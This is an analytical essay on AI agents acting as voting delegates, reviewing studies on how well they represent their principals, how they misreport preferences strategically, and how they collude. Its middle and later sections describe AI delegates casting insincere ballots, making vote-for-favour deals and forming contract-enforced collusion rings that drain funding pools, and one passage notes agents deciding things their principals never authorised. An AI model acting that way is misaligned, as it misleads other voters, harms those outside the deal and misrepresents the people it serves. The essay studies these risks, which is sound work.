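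In a more demanding test, Majumdar and colleagues examined whether AI ballots can restore the consistency a decision loses when people abstain. They removed the ballots of voters whose survey answers suggested they were likely to abstain, then replaced some of those ballots with AI ones. Of the 252 voters in the test, 126 showed little political engagement. Using AI ballots for 94 of these 126 recovered up to 50 per cent more of the lost consistency than using them for randomly chosen voters. The researchers could check the results because everyone in the test had actually voted, but people who never vote may be harder to predict.

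Letting others vote for absent voters can make the outcome less accurate than leaving their votes uncast. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulated absent voters passing their votes to other voters, and on one dataset this lowered accuracy from 0.847 to 0.825. The delegates were older and gave few points to a free clothes exchange and a project for boule, a bowling game, and both projects almost always went unfunded. A personal AI delegate might avoid this problem if it knew its principal well, but one that relied on a typical voter's views would repeat it.

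A delegate might learn more from a person's past ballots than from a survey. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) simulated 20 voters making 50 decisions in a row. When a voter was absent, a delegate used their previous ballots to estimate how much they cared about features such as cost and feasibility, then voted on their behalf. The researchers measured fairness by how long voters went without a decision they approved of and how evenly influence was spread. Both measures stayed fairly stable until voters were absent more than half the time.

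This was a favourable test, because the simulated voters weighed features the way the delegates assumed. Real people may vote out of loyalty to a neighbour or because they dislike the person making the proposal. The method also has less data on people who vote less often, so it works worst for those who most need a delegate.

### Whether people endorse or correct the result

The best evidence from a live system comes from a public platform where agents take part in discussions for their users. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report in *HABERMOLT* that the platform had 159 agents, which had written 2,404 opinions. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then write opinions from the notes on its own, or interview the user about a topic first.

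The researchers tested whether the opinions reflected different people by converting each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. Autonomous opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on topic interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, were about as similar, at 0.747.

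This suggests that when the notes do not cover a topic, the agents write what a language model would write for anyone. Longer notes did not help, and the opinions of agents that had them were, if anything, slightly more alike. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who sat through one may have had more distinctive views to begin with. Similarity is also an indirect measure, since people who agree should have similar opinions. Asking users whether the opinions were theirs would be a direct test.

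Low and colleagues let users edit or withdraw any opinion their agents had submitted, and sent them a weekly email pointing to the recent action that seemed most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform and had submitted an opinion, only 8 ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so their silence is not good evidence of endorsement. The platform also could not apply a correction to similar opinions the agent had already submitted, so users would have more to fix by hand as their agents did more.

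Using another model to check for endorsement does not seem to solve the problem. Low and colleagues had two models judge whether the platform's winning statements represented each user better than a simple summary did. One model chose the platform's statements 62 per cent of the time and the other 93 per cent.

Buterin's suggestion that an agent ask its principal when it is unsure works only if the agent can tell when it does not know what the principal wants. If a principal has said only that they like parks and dislike new taxes, the agent cannot infer how they would vote on a tax to pay for a park. According to *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), frontier models systematically fail to distinguish such cases from ones where stated preferences do settle the matter. An agent may then make a decision its principal never authorised and present it as the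 principal's own.

Sometimes principals do not know what they want. Students in the Stanford class found they were unsure what they thought about many issues. One asked his agent what it had assumed about him, and it replied that he wanted rules to make companies transparent but not to constrain them. He had never put this principle into words but recognised it as right. At other times, the students felt that Claude was doing the thinking for them. A principal's endorsement is therefore weaker evidence of what they want if the only arguments they have heard came from the delegate. It also matters whether the AI is meant to act as a trustee. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) includes a case where telling a model to act as one changed its vote on behalf of the same person.

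### Knowing how strongly the principal cares

In quadratic voting, each voter has a fixed number of credits to divide among the issues on the ballot, so they have to weigh each issue against the others. A delegate filling in the ballot therefore has to know what its principal would give up on one issue to get their way on another.

Suppose a principal has 100 voice credits and supports a library, a bus route and a car park, which they value at 6, 3 and 2. If a vote is equally likely to be decisive on each issue, a ballot's benefit is proportional to the sum of u × v over the three issues, where u is the issue's value to the principal and v is the number of votes. The table compares the best ballot with three that a mistaken delegate might cast. Negative numbers are votes against.

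| What the delegate believes | Sides it gets right | Votes on library, bus route, car park | Benefit compared with the best ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true values: 6, 3, 2 | 3 of 3 | 8.6, 4.3, 2.9 | 100% |
| All three matter equally | 3 of 3 | 5.8, 5.8, 5.8 | 91% |
| The priorities in reverse: 2, 3, 6 | 3 of 3 | 2.9, 4.3, 8.6 | 67% |
| The true strengths, but the principal opposes the car park | 2 of 3 | 8.6, 4.3, −2.9 | 84% |

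The delegate that takes the wrong side on the car park serves its principal better than the one that takes the right side on every issue but reverses the principal's priorities. A test that counts only yes and no, like the Stanford class's, would rank the second delegate higher.

Mistakes about how strongly a principal cares can be even more costly when people pay for votes with money. If the delegate thinks its principal cares twice as much as they do, the cost of the extra votes cancels out the entire benefit of voting. If it overestimates by more than that, the principal would have been better off not voting.

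Some evidence bears indirectly on how strongly people hold their preferences. When the Stanford students' agents later traded votes for tokens, almost none had information about what their students would trade away. One agent changed sides on the proposal its student cared about most. The student suspected that she had told it what she believed but not how strongly.

The studies of participatory budgeting included ballots on which people spread ten points over several projects, which is closer to quadratic voting. Majumdar and colleagues found that people ranked the projects almost identically whichever kind of ballot they used, with 97.1 per cent consistency, compared with between 71 and 76 per cent for the four language models whose figures they report. If changing the form of the ballot changes which projects a model puts first, the number of points it gives each project probably doesn't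 reliably measure how much its principal cares.

Another approach is to ask people to choose between proposals. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from an experiment in which Brazilians chose between random pairs of policies, drawn from 67 in the programmes of the two main presidential candidates in 2022. Models trained on these choices predicted a person's other choices better than the assumption that everyone always prefers the policies of the candidate on their political side. Such comparisons show which policy a person prefers but not by how much. Someone who values the library at 6 and the bus route at 3 makes the same choice as someone who values them at 6 and 5.9, but the two should cast quite different QV ballots.

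Shah and colleagues' method estimates how much weight a person gives to each feature of a proposal. Those weights could in principle supply the values that quadratic voting needs, but in their simulations the delegates used them only to decide which options to approve.

None of these studies compared a delegate's QV ballot with one its principal had filled in. To do so, researchers could have people divide 100 credits among several issues, have their delegates do the same without seeing those ballots, and calculate the lost benefit as in the table. They could then show each person both ballots without labels and ask which they preferred. Some people would also need to fill in the ballot again a week later, to show how stable their priorities are.

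Such a test should also count the questions each delegate asks. Ten issues form 45 pairs, and few people would want to compare them all. Asking how much each issue matters relative to one reference issue takes only nine questions, but if the principal misjudges the reference issue, every other value will be inaccurate too.

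## Delegates that misreport preferences to win

Even a delegate that knew its principal's preferences exactly might get the principal a better result by misstating them. This is called a strategic misreport, as opposed to a sincere ballot, which states the voter's true preferences. People have long done this, for instance by abandoning a favourite candidate who has no chance of winning. A delegate could look for such an opportunity in every vote, which few people have the time or patience to do.

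Suppose five residents are choosing a use for a vacant lot. They use the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and, with four options, gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. These are their true rankings:

| Residents | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina and one neighbour | garden | playground | café | car park |
| Two others | playground | garden | café | car park |
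| The fifth | café | playground | garden | car park |

If everyone votes sincerely, the playground wins with 12 points, ahead of the garden with 11, the café with 7 and the car park with none. Dina's delegate can get her a better result by ranking the garden first, then the café, the car park and finally the playground, even though she prefers the playground to the car park. The playground then falls to 10 points, and the garden, her first choice, wins with 11.

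### Why voting rules reward some misreports

Let f be a voting rule, s a voter's sincere ballot, B everyone else's ballots and u the voter's satisfaction with the winner. The rule is strategy-proof, meaning that misreporting never pays, if

u(f(s, B)) ≥ u(f(b, B))

for every voter, whatever their true preferences, and for every alternative ballot b and every B.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that very few rules meet this standard. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) summarises their theorem, which covers rules that turn voters' rankings into a single winner without using chance. If voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, then under any such rule there is some set of preferences at which a voter can gain by misreporting, unless the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that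 one particular voter's favourite always wins.

With only two options, majority rule is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Many of the votes that AI delegates now cast have only two options, such as yes or no on a DAO proposal. But a quorum can restore the reason to misreport. If "no" votes count towards the quorum, an opponent may do better by abstaining, so that the proposal fails for lack of turnout.

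Quadratic voting uses numbers instead of a ranking, but Georgescu and colleagues showed that it isn't strategy-proof either. The principal from the previous section has 100 credits and values a library, a bus route and a car park at 6, 3 and 2. A sincere delegate would cast 8.6, 4.3 and 2.9 votes. If the delegate is sure that the library will pass anyway, it should cast no votes for the library, 8.3 for the bus route and 5.5 for the car park. Anyone reading that ballot would think the principal doesn't care about the library, which is what the principal wants most. If too many delegates do this, the library will lose.

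### What used to hold voters back

Working out how to manipulate an election can take a lot of computation. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues trace the study of this barrier to a 1989 paper by Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick. Two years later, Bartholdi and Orlin showed that this barrier can protect the single transferable vote, in which the weakest candidates drop out round by round and their ballots pass to the voters' next choices. Such results describe how fast the computation grows in the worst case as the number of candidates rises.

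This gives small elections little protection. Five options allow 120 rankings and ten allow about 3.6 million, so a delegate that can write and run a short program can try them all. Ranking 24 projects, the number in the Zurich participatory budgeting experiment, would allow about 6 × 10²³, which is far too many to try, but a delegate only needs to find one ballot that improves the result. A person with a laptop could have run the same kind of search, but few would have gone to the trouble for a single vote.

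The other barrier is not knowing how others will vote. Suppose one of the playground's two supporters had really ranked the café first, the playground second and the garden third. The playground would still have won a sincere vote by one point, but Dina's misreport would have left the garden tied with the café, so she would have risked getting her third choice instead of her second.

A public tally can remove this barrier, though AI delegates alone do not. The agent that Capponi and colleagues tested on past DAO votes had access to the votes cast so far. A delegate that waited until just before the deadline could have almost as much information as Dina's delegate had. If every delegate waited, the tally would reveal little. A group could also keep ballots secret until voting closed.

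How much this secrecy helps seems to depend on the voting rule. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite work by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, who trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections, some of them with limited information about the other ballots. The networks learned to exploit the Borda count fairly easily but struggled to exploit instant-runoff voting, the single-winner form of the single transferable vote.

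### What AI agents do when misreporting pays

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark that tests whether language models can find misreports that get a voter a better result than an honest ballot would. It contains 600 elections, each with five voters and three to five options, under one of five voting rules. The model is given the preferences it is supposed to represent, the other four ballots and the tie-breaking order, and then votes. A program called an oracle works out the result of every ballot the model could have cast. Exactly half of the elections have at least one misreport that would get the voter a better result.

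The benchmark's main measures are below, with the scores of a voter who picks valid ballots at random.

| Measure | What it counts | Random voter |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Ballots that beat the sincere result, in elections where this is possible | 22.0% |
| Optimal manipulation | Ballots that get the best result available, in the same elections | 20.8% |
| Near miss | Ballots that differ from the sincere one but gain nothing, in the same elections | 70.8% |
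| False manipulation | Ballots that differ from the sincere one where no misreport could pay | 92.8% |
| Invalid ballot | Responses that break the rules for filling in a ballot | 0% |

The paper gives these baselines but no scores for language models, so it doesn't show how often the models misreport. Its false-manipulation measure counts any ranking that differs from the true one, even under plurality voting, where only the first choice matters. A model that shuffled only its lower choices would appear to be manipulating the vote, although this couldn't affect the result.

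The benchmark may reveal more about models' willingness to misreport than about their ability. The oracle is a short program, so a delegate that can run code could copy it and find every profitable ballot, but the benchmark limits responses to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. It also varies the instructions. In one version the model is asked for the best possible winner, in another it is asked for a ballot that follows its true preferences, and in a third it is told that honest voting is important. Comparing the results would show whether a reminder about honesty is enough to stop a model from misreporting.

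Researchers have results for matching rules, which assign people to places such as schools or jobs. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, had five agents compete for five places by submitting rankings. The agents ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which made successful misreporting as easy as possible.

Under the deferred acceptance rule, applicants first apply to their favourite school. Each school provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. Applying to a popular school first therefore doesn't hurt an applicant's chances at other schools, and the rule is strategy-proof for applicants. Under the Boston rule, each acceptance is final. If a popular school rejects an applicant, their second choice may already have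 accepted someone it ranks lower, so an applicant can do better by putting a safer school first.

The agents mostly responded to this difference as theory predicts. With two sets of preferences that other researchers had also given to people, the agents were truthful 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent for people. Under the Boston rule, the agents often misreported, and those that did tended to get better places than they would have if everyone had been truthful.

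The pattern was weaker under more complicated rules. Under top trading cycles, applicants in effect swap their priorities at different schools. This rule is strategy-proof, but Gemini agents were typically truthful only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance sometimes rewards misreporting, but agents that misreported often did worse. Truthfulness averaged 58 per cent across all the rules when the researchers described the setting as a job market and 62 per cent when they described it as school admissions.

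Some agents named the rules and their best strategies unprompted, so they may have been recalling textbook results. They might do less well with a rule that a DAO had just invented. Matching avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each applicant cares only about their own place, whereas everyone in a vote gets the same outcome. The agents' behaviour under the Boston rule is therefore probably a better guide to how they would act in votes with three or more options than their honesty under deferred acceptance.

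Agents can also misreport by mistake. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) studied this under strategy-proof rules, including the second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you, since your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. Four older models, including GPT-4o, underbid by an average of $0.50 to $5.30 on items worth up to $49. When the price rose gradually and agents only had to decide whether to stay in, the average shortfall was $0.10 to $1.20.

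In school matching, the models put 4.2 per cent of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Explaining that a rejection would only redirect their application also helped, reducing this to 0.2 per cent. But asking them to think one step ahead raised it to 7.8 per cent, and asking what other students expected them to do raised it to 9.1 per cent. A principal who tells a delegate to outwit the other voters could therefore make it worse at its job.

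Newer models made almost no errors in the standard auction, but rewording the rules could still cause mistakes. With one rewording, Claude Sonnet 5's bids were off by an average of $8.70, largely because the model used the formula for a different kind of auction. Clearer rules should reduce such mistakes, but under the Borda count or the Boston rule they might also make it easier for delegates to find ways to cheat.

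### When principals mislead their own delegates

A delegate can vote exactly as instructed and still misrepresent its principal, if the principal has not told it everything. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a preferred position θ on a scale and wants the joint decision to be as close to it as possible. Their delegates start from the same default position μ, which reflects what the model assumes about people in general. If someone reveals a share α of the information about their preferences, their delegate's expected position is

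λ(α) × θ + (1 − λ(α)) × μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as α does. The decision is the average of the two delegates' positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between θ and the decision, plus a communication cost c(α) that grows without limit as they approach full disclosure.

Chen and colleagues run simulations with λ(α) = α and c(α) = −ln(1 − α). Suppose the default is 0 and both Alice and Bob want 3. In equilibrium, each reveals two-thirds of their information and the decision is 2, even though they agree. Each relies on the other to move the decision away from the default. If they minimised their combined loss instead, each would reveal about 76 per cent and the decision would be about 2.3.

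Now suppose Alice wants 3 and Bob wants −3. Each reveals eight-ninths of their information to counter the other, and the decision is 0, the same as if they had decided in person. Chen and colleagues prove that opposed members generally reveal more than members who agree, and that nobody reveals everything. They also show that the person further from the default reveals at least as much as the other. Most of the burden of revealing information therefore falls on people with unusual views, while someone close to the default can reveal nothing and still be fairly well represented.

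In this game people can withhold information but cannot lie. If they could lie, averaging their positions would reward exaggeration. Suppose the delegates believe whatever they hear, and Bob truthfully says −3. Alice can claim to want 9, which moves the average to 3, the outcome she wants. Bob has the same incentive to exaggerate in the other direction. In a larger group, taking the median instead would remove this incentive, as long as everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own position.

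Forbidding delegates to misreport would therefore not guarantee sincere ballots. Dina could falsely tell an honest delegate that she hates playgrounds, and it would vote accordingly. She would have to work out the lie herself or ask another AI what to say, so the ban would favour principals who were good strategists or willing to deceive their delegates.

### When some delegates are better strategists

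Hoshino and colleagues point out that rules open to manipulation reward people who understand the system and disadvantage those who are honest or poorly informed. If delegates do the strategic thinking, this advantage may go to whoever has the best model.

Project Deal, in which agents traded goods for Anthropic's employees, tested, among other things, whether stronger models would have an advantage. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, agents running on Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals on average than those running on Haiku. They also sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The 186 deals came to just over $4,000, or about $22 each, so the stronger model was worth roughly 11 to 12% of the average price.

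AI Directory reports that Anthropic ran four versions of the market, three of them only for research. In the real one, everyone had the most advanced model, so the comparison between strong and weak agents comes from the research versions.

How the agents were instructed may help explain why people did not notice when they had a weaker agent. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, Claude had interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, their target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Someone who asked for $20 and got $21 would have had good reason to be pleased, even if a stronger agent could have got $24.

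A pleasant negotiation is not a reliable sign of a good deal either. Hoshino and colleagues cite an AI negotiation competition in which warmer agents reached more agreements and left their counterparts more satisfied than more dominant agents did, but won less money.

In a vote, even publishing the ballots would not expose misreporting. The playground's supporters would see that Dina had ranked the playground last, but they could not tell whether she disliked playgrounds or had a delegate that was better at voting strategically than theirs.

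### Whether equal skill would solve the problem

If everyone had an equally capable delegate, voters who are good at strategy would lose their advantage. This has some merit, because the theory behind quadratic voting with money assumes that people calculate how many votes to buy, and capable delegates would bring practice closer to it. Hoshino and colleagues note that even the Boston rule can sometimes give applicants better places than deferred acceptance if they all know one another's preferences and choose the right strategies. Human participants in experiments have had trouble finding those strategies.

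But equally skilled delegates can also leave nearly everyone worse off. Suppose the two delegates for the garden's supporters rank the playground last, and the two for the playground's supporters rank the garden last. All four put the café second and the car park third. The café wins with 11 points, ahead of the playground with 8, the garden with 7 and the car park with 4. Yet four of the five residents prefer both the garden and the playground to the café.

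One measure in the benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues is group welfare, which in this example is the average number of points the winner would get from the residents' true rankings. It is 2.4 when everyone is sincere, 2.2 when only Dina misreports and 1.4 when all four delegates do.

A more far-sighted delegate might anticipate this. If Dina's delegate ranked the playground second and the café last while the other three stuck to their misreports, the playground would win by 10 points to 9. But the other delegates could anticipate that too, so each delegate's best ballot would depend on what it thought the others were guessing. Delegates could avoid this guesswork by agreeing on their ballots in advance, but that would make joint manipulation easier.

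The ballots would also become less informative. In the example, the car park gets four points even though all five residents like it least, and a council might conclude that there was some demand for parking. Hoshino and colleagues list reliable information for policymaking as an advantage of strategy-proof rules. Shah and colleagues simulated delegates that learned what absent voters wanted from the voters' previous ballots. If those ballots had been strategic, the delegates would have learned the wrong preferences and used them in later votes.

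Of the two views, the worry about lost information seems stronger, at least for votes with several options or a budget to divide. Delegates would level the field only if they were of similar quality, which Project Deal gives little reason to expect, while misreporting makes ballots less informative even if all the delegates are equally good. Whether a delegate should misreport when its principal would gain depends partly on what it owes the other voters. A group could ask delegates to state their principals' preferences separately, with no effect on the result. Delegates would then have less reason to misstate those preferences, but also less reason to report them carefully.

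## Deals between delegates

In the vote on the vacant lot, four delegates tried to outwit one another, and the café won although all four principals preferred two other options. Had the delegates talked beforehand, they could have agreed to rank the options sincerely, and the playground would have won. But talking could also have led to a worse agreement. Suppose everyone else votes sincerely, and Dina's delegate pays one of the playground's supporters $20 to rank the garden first and the playground second. The garden then wins by 12 points to 11. Compared with a sincere vote, the agreement to be sincere leaves no one worse off, while the payment harms the playground's other supporter and the fifth resident, who had no say in it.

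### When a deal counts as collusion

Collusion is joint action by voters or bidders that depends on an agreement, a payment or a threat of punishment and gains them influence or money at others' expense. The gain is at others' expense if the others end up with less than they would have if everyone had acted sincerely and separately.

People who build a coalition look for others who already agree with them or try to persuade those who don't. If two clubs both want a cycle path and campaign for it together, their members would vote for it even if the alliance broke up the day before the vote. Someone who backs a project only because of a promised favour would stop backing it if the deal fell through.

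Vote trading is harder to classify. A hypothetical town has three districts, North, South and East, with one vote each. If a bridge is built, North gains 5 and the other two districts lose 1 each. If a library is built, South gains 5 and the others lose 1 each. If the districts vote sincerely, both projects lose by 2 votes to 1, but North and South can pass both by voting for each other's project. The table shows what each district gains or loses from this trade, and how the results change if each project makes the other districts lose 3 each, or if East joins the trade with a clinic that would give it 5 and make the others lose 1 each.

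| Trade | North | South | East | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North and South trade, projects cost others 1 each | +4 | +4 | −2 | +6 |
| North and South trade, projects cost others 3 each | +2 | +2 | −6 | −2 |
| All three trade, projects cost others 1 each | +3 | +3 | +3 | +9 |

Under this definition, a trade between only North and South is collusion because it leaves East worse off, while a trade among all three districts is not, because everyone gains. A town might still tolerate the version of the North-South trade that leaves the town 6 better off, because majority rule gives the two districts no other way to show how much they care.

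Quadratic voting does give them a way. If the districts buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, the cheaper bridge passes by 5 to 2 and the more expensive one fails by 6 to 5. Both decisions are right, and nobody has to trade votes. Trading votes can correct a mistake under majority rule, but it can cause one under quadratic voting. Suppose North and South agree to vote for their joint interest when the projects are expensive. Together they gain 5 − 3, or 2, from the bridge, so each casts two votes for it and it passes by 4 to 3. The library passes in the same way, and the town ends up 2 worse off.

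### What colluders gain under quadratic voting

The gain from colluding is easy to calculate when voters have a fixed budget of voice credits. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for Optimism, an Ethereum network that rewards projects after they have proved useful. In Optimism's first funding round, a selected group of voters used a form of quadratic voting. They could not spread their credits over several wallets, which ruled out fake identities, but they could still make deals with each other.

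Suppose Mira and Jonas have T credits each, and each cares about only one project, their own. If they vote separately, each project gets √T votes. If they make a deal in which Mira's project gets x credits from her and T − x from Jonas, it receives

√x + √(T − x)

votes. This is largest when x is half of T, so both of them should split their credits equally. Each project then gets 2 × √(T/2) = √(2T) votes, which is √2 times as many as before. With 100 credits each, both projects go from 10 votes to about 14.

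The same reasoning works for larger groups. If n voters each give T/n credits to every member's project, each project gets

n × √(T/n) = √(nT)

votes, or √n times what one supporter could cast alone. Four voters can double their votes this way, and a hundred can multiply them by ten, without anyone spending more. They gain because the first votes on any project are the cheapest. Going from nine votes to ten costs Jonas 19 credits, which would buy more than four votes on a project he has not yet supported.

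In the model Yu and colleagues use, each project's share of the money equals its share of the votes. If ten voters each back their own project, every project gets 10 per cent. If two of them collude, their projects get about 13 per cent each and the others drop to about 9 per cent. If all ten collude, every project gets 10 per cent again, but every ballot now backs every project and no longer shows which one the voter prefers. Nobody could detect the deal from the ballots alone, because a voter who sincerely valued all the projects equally would vote the same way.

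Voters with more mixed preferences can also gain from deals. Georgescu and colleagues look for deals that leave every option's total unchanged, raise no member's cost and lower at least one member's. Voters on opposite sides can do this by dropping votes that cancel out. Suppose five voters cast 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes on an option, which add up to 3 and cost 157 credits. If they cast 0, 0, 2, 0 and 1 instead, the total is still 3 but the cost is 5. They can spend the 152 credits they save elsewhere on the ballot, which reduces the influence of people outside the deal there.

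Voters can also save credits by swapping votes. If one voter casts 6, 5 and −4 votes on three options and another casts 10, 1 and −1, the first can switch to 7, 4 and −3 and the second to 9, 2 and −2. The totals stay the same, but the first voter uses 74 credits instead of 77 and the second uses 89 instead of 102. Georgescu and colleagues expect such opportunities in almost any real electorate, because people's preferences are rarely perfectly aligned. Delegates that shared their draft ballots could find these swaps in seconds.

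According to Georgescu and colleagues, Weyl responds to the problem of collusion by arguing that a coalition must be large relative to the electorate to spoil the results of QV. They give the example of the square root of the number of voters, which for an electorate like California's would be several thousand people. Organising that many people is difficult. But by the same measure, ten people would be enough in a DAO vote with a hundred participants, and Georgescu and colleagues agree that collusion can be a problem in small elections. The argument is also weaker for large electorates if delegates do the organising, since software can easily contact thousands of potential partners.

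### Why colluders are tempted to cheat

Mira and Jonas's deal depends on trust, because once Mira has spent half her credits on Jonas's project, he gains by spending all of his own on it too. Pasquini analyses the same temptation in quadratic funding, where two founders can donate to each other's projects to draw money from the matching pool.

Suppose each founder has $100 and counts every dollar their project receives as a dollar gained. They can put it all into their own project or split it equally between the two. If both keep to their own projects, each project receives $100 and nobody gains. If both split, each project receives (√50 + √50)², or $200, so each founder is $100 better off. If only Mira splits, Jonas's project receives (√100 + √50)², or about $291, while hers receives $50. With enough money in the pool for a full match, the net gains are:

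| | Jonas splits his money | Jonas keeps to his own project |
|---|---|---|
| **Mira splits her money** | Mira $100, Jonas $100 | Mira −$50, Jonas $191 |
| **Mira keeps to her own project** | Mira $191, Jonas −$50 | Mira $0, Jonas $0 |

Whatever Jonas does, Mira does better by keeping to her own project. She gets $191 instead of $100 if he splits, and breaks even instead of losing $50 if he doesn't. Jonas is in the same position, so neither splits. Each player's best choice therefore leaves both worse off than if both had split, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The result is good for everyone else, because the founders' profit would have come out of the matching pool.

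Buterin and colleagues rely on the temptation to cheat to protect QF from larger groups. In their example, the pool pays a tenth of the full match (α = 0.1), and 100 people each put $1,000 into a project and share what it receives. By their calculation, the project receives $1 million, so each person gets $10,000, a profit of $9,000. If one member secretly contributes nothing, the project still receives $980,100. That member's share is $9,801, all of it profit, so cheating earns an extra $801. The cartel collapses if enough members reason this way.

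They also put the minimum size of a profitable group at 1/α, or ten people in this example. That figure leaves out the part of the donations that projects keep regardless of the match. With that part included, a group of n people who donate equally makes a profit of α × (n − 1) on each dollar. Small groups can therefore profit too, though not by much. Two people would earn 10 cents on the dollar, while eleven would double their money.

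Repeated rounds weaken the protection. Gitcoin held a round every two or three months, so if Jonas cheated Mira once, she could refuse to support him ever again. Pasquini proves that this threat can sustain mutual support between founders as long as they don't know which round will be the last. With the payoffs in the table, Jonas gets $191 once if he cheats and $100 in every round if he stays loyal. He does better by staying loyal if he values the next round at least 48 per cent as much as the current one.

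When matching money is short, cheating becomes more attractive relative to splitting. If the pool can pay only a twentieth of the full match, about the lower end of Pasquini's estimates for Gitcoin, splitting earns each founder $5, while cheating a loyal partner earns $57. To have reason to keep his promise, Jonas would then have to value the next round at least 91 per cent as much as this one. Larger rings withstand cheating better. Pasquini calculates that even with so little matching money, members of a ring of 25 make a profit if 60 per cent of them keep their promises. Rings that span several funding categories do even better, because their members aren't competing for the same pool.

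In two Gitcoin rounds in late 2020, at least 20 per cent of the donations that project teams made to other projects were reciprocated. Some of this may have been collusion, but teams working on related software often know and value one another's work, and donation records don't show why anyone gave.

### Deals that software enforces

So far, Mira and Jonas could only make promises, but their delegates could use a blockchain contract. Each delegate deposits $100. Once both deposits arrive, the contract donates $50 from each to each project. If one deposit is missing after a day, the contract returns the other. Neither side can take the other's money and keep its own, so the table's two outcomes in which one founder cheats are no longer possible. The delegates choose only between signing, which earns each principal $100, and not signing, which earns them nothing.

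Buterin and colleagues recognise that a cartel can last if someone monitors its members closely and punishes those who don't pay. A contract that collects all the money in advance makes monitoring and punishment unnecessary. In a ring of 25 members with $100 each, the contract gives $4 from each member to every project in the ring. If the pool pays a twentieth of the full match, each project receives $220 and each member makes a profit of $120. The profit comes from the same pool that pays for everyone else's projects, so as more rings form, less is left for people who donate sincerely.

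People can sign such contracts without AI, but finding 24 partners, settling the terms and arranging the payments is a lot of work for $120. A delegate could do this work in every round, and because it casts the ballot, it can also let the contract control its vote.

It is less certain that delegates would negotiate efficiently. *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes an experiment that the instructor of the Stanford class had run earlier, in which Claude agents had to share a limited pool of tokens and could write their own constitution. After twelve sessions, the constitution had grown from under two hundred words to almost ten thousand, and the agents were spending nearly all their debating time on procedure.

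A contract must also be able to check that its members kept their promises. This is easy when donations are public, as they are on a blockchain. If ballots are secret and voters cannot prove how they voted, the contract cannot check, which is why Georgescu and colleagues recommend complete secrecy. Buterin and colleagues suggest keeping α modest and auditing small groups that receive a lot of money. An auditor would notice 25 donors who had all given $4 to the same 25 projects, but the delegates could hide the pattern by varying the amounts, which would reduce the profit only a little.

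Binding deals can also help everyone. In the trade among all three districts, the district that gets its project first has a reason to break its promise to the others. A contract would keep it from doing so, so banning all binding deals would prevent some good trades as well as bad ones.

### What agents do when they can make deals

The Stanford class tested binding deals among its agents. Each student's agent entered a virtual chamber with 100 tokens and voted on three shareholder proposals, chosen because they had divided the students most. The agents could make public statements and offer one another tokens for votes. Once an agent accepted an offer, the software cast the promised vote, even if the agent later tried to vote differently. The students could watch but not intervene.

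One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the two he cared about more. It ranked first in the class's token ranking, and the student said this trade matched his wishes better than anything else the agent did. Nobody had told the agent to trade across issues, but the instructors think the trade may have been a fluke. Another agent sold its vote on every proposal.

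Many of the other deals made little sense. Agents often paid others that were already voting their way, even though they could see the running tally. Supporters of a proposal that is losing 18 to 12 need to win over four opponents, and paying the twelve who already agree adds no votes. These payments could have been useful because a binding deal stops anyone else from buying the same vote, but the instructors saw no sign of a coherent strategy. They ran the chamber only once, with tokens that were worth nothing outside it, and want to run it twenty more times with varied rules.

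Without enforcement, agents seem to break most of their deals. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play a game in which they could keep their tokens or put them into a common pool that benefited everyone. Every five rounds the agents elected a manager, who could fine or reward the others. Candidates could send voters private messages.

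In groups whose members all ran on the same model, the researchers compared an unpaid manager with one who earned five tokens a round. The table shows how often agents offered favours for votes per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Unpaid manager | Paid manager |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
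| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

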